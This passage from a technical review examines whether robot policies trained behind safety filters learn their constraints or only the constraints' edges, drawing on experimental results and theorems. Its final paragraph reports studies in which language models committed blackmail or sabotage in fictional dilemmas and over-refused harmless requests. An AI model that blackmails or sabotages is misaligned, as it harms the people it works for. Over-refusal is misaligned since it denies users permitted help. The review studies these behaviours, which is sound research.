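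The table gives success rates for their PPO policies with a filter that switches to a backup controller when it predicts danger:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

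The penalty reduced the dependence in 2D but didn't remove it. Within a single row, some random seeds produced a dependent policy and others did not, so one good training run is weak evidence about a method. Hamilton and colleagues also found that the most reliable way to get a policy that works without a filter was to train without one and penalize violations. Yang and colleagues likewise got a strong result with only a penalty, but this approach is useful only where crashing during training is acceptable.

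*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) also tests CBF-RL as a competitor to its own method. A single robot had to avoid obstacles that it could sense only at close range. CBF-RL avoided collisions in 67.7% of episodes for a robot controlled through acceleration, 56.3% for a car-like robot and 88.5% for a small simulated quadrotor, compared with 95% to 100% for the paper's own method. So CBF-RL can fail even with only one robot when the dynamics are harder.

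But the barrier they gave CBF-RL was faulty, at least for the first of these robots. At a distance of 0.2 from an obstacle, it permits a head-on speed of 0.75. With a maximum deceleration of 1 along each axis, the robot may need about 0.28 to stop. A policy could learn this constraint perfectly and still crash, so the low success rates may be due more to the barrier than to CBF-RL. Gadipudi and colleagues chose gains that let a robot brake in time when it approaches an obstacle head-on, but CBF-RL still had many collisions in their tests.

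### When removal changes nothing

Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, trained a simulated quadrotor with PPO and a filter that limits its tilt to 60 degrees and makes it lose rotational energy. Turning the filter off had almost no effect. The average sideways error went from 6.9 to 6.7 centimetres on the training path and from 4.2 to 4.1 on a circle. For a policy trained without the filter, it was about 16. They conclude that the policy has internalized the limits.

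The filter clearly improved training, but the tests without it don't show that the policy learned the limits. For those tests, Cesareo and colleagues report tracking error and reward but not how often the drone exceeded its 60-degree tilt limit. Once the drone has settled on the circle, it needs a tilt of only about 18 degrees, so a drone that tracks well will stay far below 60 degrees whether or not its policy has learned anything about the limit. Testing whether a policy has learned a constraint requires a task in which breaking that constraint would improve performance.

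### Policies trained through the filter

Nearly all of these experiments treated the filter as part of the environment or, like distillation, passed no gradient through it, so there is little evidence on policies trained through the filter.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments that kept the filter on and counted how often it corrected the policy. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) tested drones in narrow mazes with a filter built as a network layer. Even with the full training dataset, the layer corrected about two fifths of the policy's proposals. In one test, about two thirds of the filtered policy's proposals broke the constraint, although every acceleration the drone applied satisfied it. Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor policies also needed a correction at almost every step when trained through the filter without a repair.

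A high correction rate doesn't prove that a policy would crash on its own, since many corrections may be tiny. Still, one would expect frequent corrections when the gradient has no component that pulls unsafe proposals back across the boundary. The distance loss and the penalty critic supply that pull, but no one seems to have tested whether either produces a policy that can fly without its filter.

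Some designs never remove the filter. Wu and colleagues deploy their competing robots with the same filter used in training, and consider this essential.

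## Whether the policy has learned the reason or only the edge

A drone that flies safely without its filter has learned where to stop, at least in scenes like the ones it trained in. It is harder to say whether it has learned why, partly because "learning the reason" is too vague to measure. Splitting it into four levels makes it testable:

| Level | Test | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the policy with its filter | an unsound filter |
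| 2 | Remove the filter | dependence on the filter |
| 3 | Remove the filter, then move the constraint or change the scene | memorized stopping points |
| 4 | Test whether the policy can predict the hazard from which the engineer derived the constraint | knowledge of the edge alone |

Any policy passes level 1 if the filter is sound. The removal tests in the previous section were tests of level 2.

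For level 4, suppose a filter limits a robot's speed to 2 metres per second for each metre between it and a wall. The engineer chose this limit because the brakes can slow the robot by 6 metres per second every second, so from 2 metres per second it stops within 0.33 metres. Then the brakes wear down to a quarter of their strength and nobody updates the limit. The robot now needs 1.33 metres to stop, but the old limit lets it travel at 2 metres per second until it is 1 metre from the wall. A policy that has learned only the edge will hit the wall. A policy that can predict collisions could slow down earlier, once it has observed the weaker braking.

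Passing level 4 doesn't guarantee passing the other levels. A network could predict collisions perfectly and still cause them if the reward were high enough.

### Same limits, same policy

There is a short argument that training through a fixed filter can't take a policy to level 4. As shown earlier, two constraints with the same limits in and around every state the learner visits produce the same updates, even if their purposes differ. The two trained networks are then identical, so neither can contain information about its own constraint's purpose that the other lacks.

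Suppose a robot always starts at the far end of a corridor with a cold motor, which warms up as the robot drives towards a wall. One engineer limits its speed because of the wall and another because of the heat. By coincidence, both limits fall from 2 metres per second to 1 and then to 0.5, so both engineers end up with the same policy. If the robot then starts next to the wall with a cold motor, the first engineer's limit is 0.5 and the second's is 2. Any speed the policy proposes will be too fast for the first engineer or needlessly slow for the second. More training on the old runs wouldn't help, because the two limits are always the same in those runs.

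The argument about gradients also applies to a penalty on corrections and to a loss that trains the policy to imitate the filter. Both depend on the same limits, so the policy can't learn the purpose of those limits from them either. It could reach level 2 through the penalty or the loss without learning anything about walls or motors.

The argument applies only to what filtered training adds. A network that already learned about walls from other data might keep that knowledge, and a network that sees the wall through a camera might happen to generalize correctly.

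Inferring goals from behaviour raises a similar problem. Suppose an expert's reward peaks at $(3,0)$ but a constraint caps $u_1$ at 1, so the expert chooses $(1,0)$. An observer could explain this equally well with a reward that peaks at $(1,0)$ and no constraint. If the cap rises to 2, the expert moves to $(2,0)$, but the observer's model still predicts $(1,0)$. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, without restrictions on the possible rewards, a reward inferred from behaviour need not carry over to new dynamics and new constraints. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) aims to avoid this problem by inferring a task reward and a separate constraint, which a robot can reuse in other tasks.

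### What varied states reveal

One reply is that a policy trains in many states, and together they reveal much more about a constraint than a single state does. Take the point robot and its round obstacle from the background. At $(-1.5,0)$ the filter limits the robot's speed in the direction $(1,0)$ to 0.5. At $(0,-2)$ it limits the speed in the direction $(0,1)$ to 1. Lines drawn from the two positions in these directions meet at the origin, so that is the obstacle's centre. The two limits then give

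$$\alpha(1.5-D)=0.5,\qquad \alpha(2-D)=1,$$

and therefore $D=1$ and $\alpha=1$. For someone who knows that the obstacle is round, two corrected proposals are enough to work out its position, its size and the filter's gain. A neural network doesn't do this algebra, but its training data contain the information.

Another good practical reason to vary the states is to separate conditions that usually occur together. If some runs in the corridor start near the wall with a cold motor, the two engineers' filters give different corrections and can produce different policies.

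The policy learns only the shape of the forbidden region. The circle could be a pillar, a hole in the floor or a patch of wet paint, and the policy would not learn which. Knowing the shape helps at level 3, because a policy that has learned how the limit depends on distance can apply the same rule to an obstacle elsewhere, if it can sense where that obstacle is.

### What gradients through time reveal

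If a learner differentiates through time, two constraints that treat its current action alike can still give it different gradients on its earlier actions. These gradients show how earlier actions affect later limits, so the learner can learn about the consequences of its actions as well as the position of the edge.

The only consequence in these gradients is lost reward. The learner can learn that a fast approach now means a lower speed limit later, but not what would happen if it ignored the limit, because it never does so in any trajectory.

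### When the edge is enough

An engineer might reply that a robot doesn't need to know any of this, because whoever designed the barrier function worked out in advance how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. A policy that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere is safe even if it can't predict collisions.

Gadipudi and colleagues' collision proof supports this for robots that control their velocity directly, since it doesn't depend on what the obstacle is or why hitting it would be bad. The proof requires violations to stay small in every state the robot reaches, so the training data have to cover the boundary well.

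This is a convincing reply as long as the constraint is right and stays right. The robot with worn brakes shows what can happen when it doesn't. A policy that has learned only the edge also has little basis for choosing between actions when all of them break some constraint. The filter that Gadipudi and colleagues use for robots with momentum penalizes a violation of a given size equally whether the robot is about to hit a wall or another robot, so imitating it gives a policy no basis for preferring the wall.

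### Good policies often drive at the limit

A policy that always acts at the edge of the safe action set may still have learned the reason for the constraint, because the best safe action is often at the edge. If the reward still has a slope at the best safe action, that action must lie on the boundary. If it were inside the set, a small step up the slope would be both safe and better. Similarly, a driver who is late may drive at the speed limit even if they know exactly why the limit exists.

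Staying away from the edge isn't evidence that the policy has learned the reason either. The reward may peak inside the safe action set, or a large penalty may have made the policy too cautious. To tell the difference, one has to move the edge and see whether the policy's actions shift with it.

The margin a policy leaves can be more informative when its actions are executed with random error. Suppose there is no filter, the limit is 1, and the reward is minus half the squared distance from a peak at 3. The executed speed differs from the chosen one by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best speed to choose is about 0.76 if the penalty for crossing the limit is 10, and about 0.61 if it is 1,000. A policy trained behind a perfect filter gets the same signal in both cases, so it can't learn to leave the right margin for each. Changing the severity of the hazard would therefore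 be another way to test for level 4.

### Three robots in training, twenty in the test

The clearest test of level 3 changes the team size. Gadipudi and colleagues took policies trained with three robots and ran them, without a filter or further training, in teams of up to twenty. The robots controlled their acceleration and sensed only their surroundings. There were no collisions with up to eight robots. When starting points and goals were random, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to sixteen robots and in 3.3% with twenty.

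It was harder when all the robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Collisions then appeared in teams of more than twelve, mostly with obstacles, which have a smaller safety margin than other robots. With sixteen robots, the training method made a huge difference:

| Training with three robots | Episodes with a collision, sixteen robots | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100% | 99.7% |
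| Executed actions | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 13% | 99.6% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 7% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 2% | 92.6% |

The second row shows why level 3 needs its own test. With three robots, the policy that learned only from executed actions collided in 8% of episodes, so it came fairly close to level 2. With sixteen, it collided in every episode. More robots create more chances for a collision, but that applies to the distilled policies too. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the failure to missing data, since filtered training with three robots contains no crowded near-collisions.

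The distilled policies reach level 3 for this kind of change, fully in teams of up to eight and mostly in larger ones. The two real flights also support this, because their policy had trained with three drones and flew five without any contact.

The policy's inputs make this easier. For each nearby robot or obstacle, the policy receives the value of the filter's barrier function and the direction in which it increases, along with the object's size, type and relative motion. An attention mechanism combines these inputs for any number of objects. Because the inputs change when the scene does, the policy only has to learn how to respond to the edge, not where it is. The inputs alone are not enough, since the undistilled policies had the same ones and still failed.

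A test with three robots can't predict how safe the policy will be with sixteen. With three robots, every setting of the distillation weight gave a perfect safety record. With sixteen, the collision rate was 36% at a weight of 10, 7% at the standard weight of 50 and 1.3% at a weight of 100. Tripling the weight on the reward also raised the collision rate to 36%. An engineer who tuned the policy for goals reached in the training scene would have picked one of the worst settings for a larger team without seeing any warning.

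The theory doesn't fully cover larger teams. For robots that control their velocity directly, a typical violation of the barrier condition grew from 0.05 metres per second with five robots to 0.17 with sixteen, and the collision rate rose from 0.7% to 16.3%. With sixteen robots, the mean squared violation was roughly ten times as large as in the distillation data, so the already loose bound on the collision probability becomes about ten times looser.

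All these tests used the same barrier function, margins and gains. They show that a policy can apply the constraint it trained with in a crowd it hasn't seen, but not what happens when the constraint changes.

### A constraint given as a picture

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) changes the constraint itself, though it trains a filter rather than a policy. A user shows the system a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in one part of a table, and the filter intervenes when the robot is about to produce something similar. It relies on a world model, a network trained on recorded data to predict what follows an action. During training, any image from those recordings can serve as the forbidden outcome, so the filter is trained on many constraints.

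In simulation, the task was to keep a car out of a circle with a half-metre radius around the position shown in the picture. Over 50 constraints, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 0.942. A filter trained for one fixed circle scored 0.965 on that circle. The flexible filter was only slightly less accurate, and it could handle circles that the fixed one could not.

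When the filter trained with only nine representative constraints, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.845. This suggests that transfer requires varied constraints, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the restricted filter replaced each new constraint at test time with the most similar of its nine. If those nine were spread evenly over the car's 3-by-3-metre area, the substitute circle would be about 0.38 metres from the correct position on average, a large error for a circle of this size. Even a perfect filter would make mistakes if it were given the wrong circle. The car also stayed safe in similar shares of runs under the two versions' backup policies (92.4% and 90.4%).

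A test on a real robot arm avoids part of this problem. The arm swept small objects across a table, and three fixed filters each guarded one region. When the forbidden region lay between two of these regions, none of the fixed filters flagged it as unsafe, but AnySafe did. Changing a single threshold can also make AnySafe's forbidden region larger or smaller without retraining.

AnySafe reaches level 3 because it stays mostly safe when the constraint moves. It also has part of what level 4 requires, since its world model predicts whether the robot is about to enter the forbidden region. But a person still has to supply the image that defines the constraint, and the system has no information about why the outcome it shows is bad. Agrawal and colleagues also limit the claim to images in the world model's training data. A policy behind this filter could still be at level 1.

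### Does level 3 imply level 4?

If a policy copes with enough changes, perhaps it must be able to predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as $n$ steps, and whose chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They show how to recover a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, the recovered estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

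$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The agent's choices between goals reveal which outcomes it treats as more likely, and longer goals require a more accurate model. But Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy reveals nothing about these probabilities if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. A policy that only has to satisfy a barrier condition at the current moment may similarly reveal little, while one that plans around later limits has to predict more.

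The theorem gives little reassurance about rare hazards. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a collision. Even for a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps, the bound allows an error of about 0.006, six times the true probability. The agent could treat the collision as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which isn't true if a collision can destroy the robot.

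When a policy behind a filter proposes driving into an obstacle, it stops safely just in front of it. To become very good at many tasks in this filtered environment, the policy would have to contain an accurate model of it, in which driving at obstacles is harmless. General competence gained this way could therefore make the policy's predictions about what happens without the filter less accurate.

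Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, come closer to linking the two levels. They prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. The proof covers only tasks like classification, where the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, whereas a robot's actions do. The required set of changes is also very large, and a bigger team is only one kind of change. None of the experiments on filtered policies described here tests level 4 directly, for example by weakening the brakes without changing the barrier.

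Developers can give a language model the reason for a rule in words, which makes it easier to compare training with and without reasons. The comparison with robots is loose, though, because these models are not trained through a constraint layer. The AI company Anthropic trains its model Claude with a constitution that explains most of its rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a few well-understood rules will generalize better than "unexplained constraints". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude in fictional dilemmas that offered a chance to commit blackmail or sabotage. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%, while training on examples that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained models to turn down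 harmful requests. A Llama model trained only on the reasons answered 71% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 48% for training on bare refusals and 39% for training on both, and it was about as safe. But the content of the reasons may not explain all of the improvement. When *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rate conversations, adding explanations improved its ratings, but so did adding certain kinds of random word sequences.
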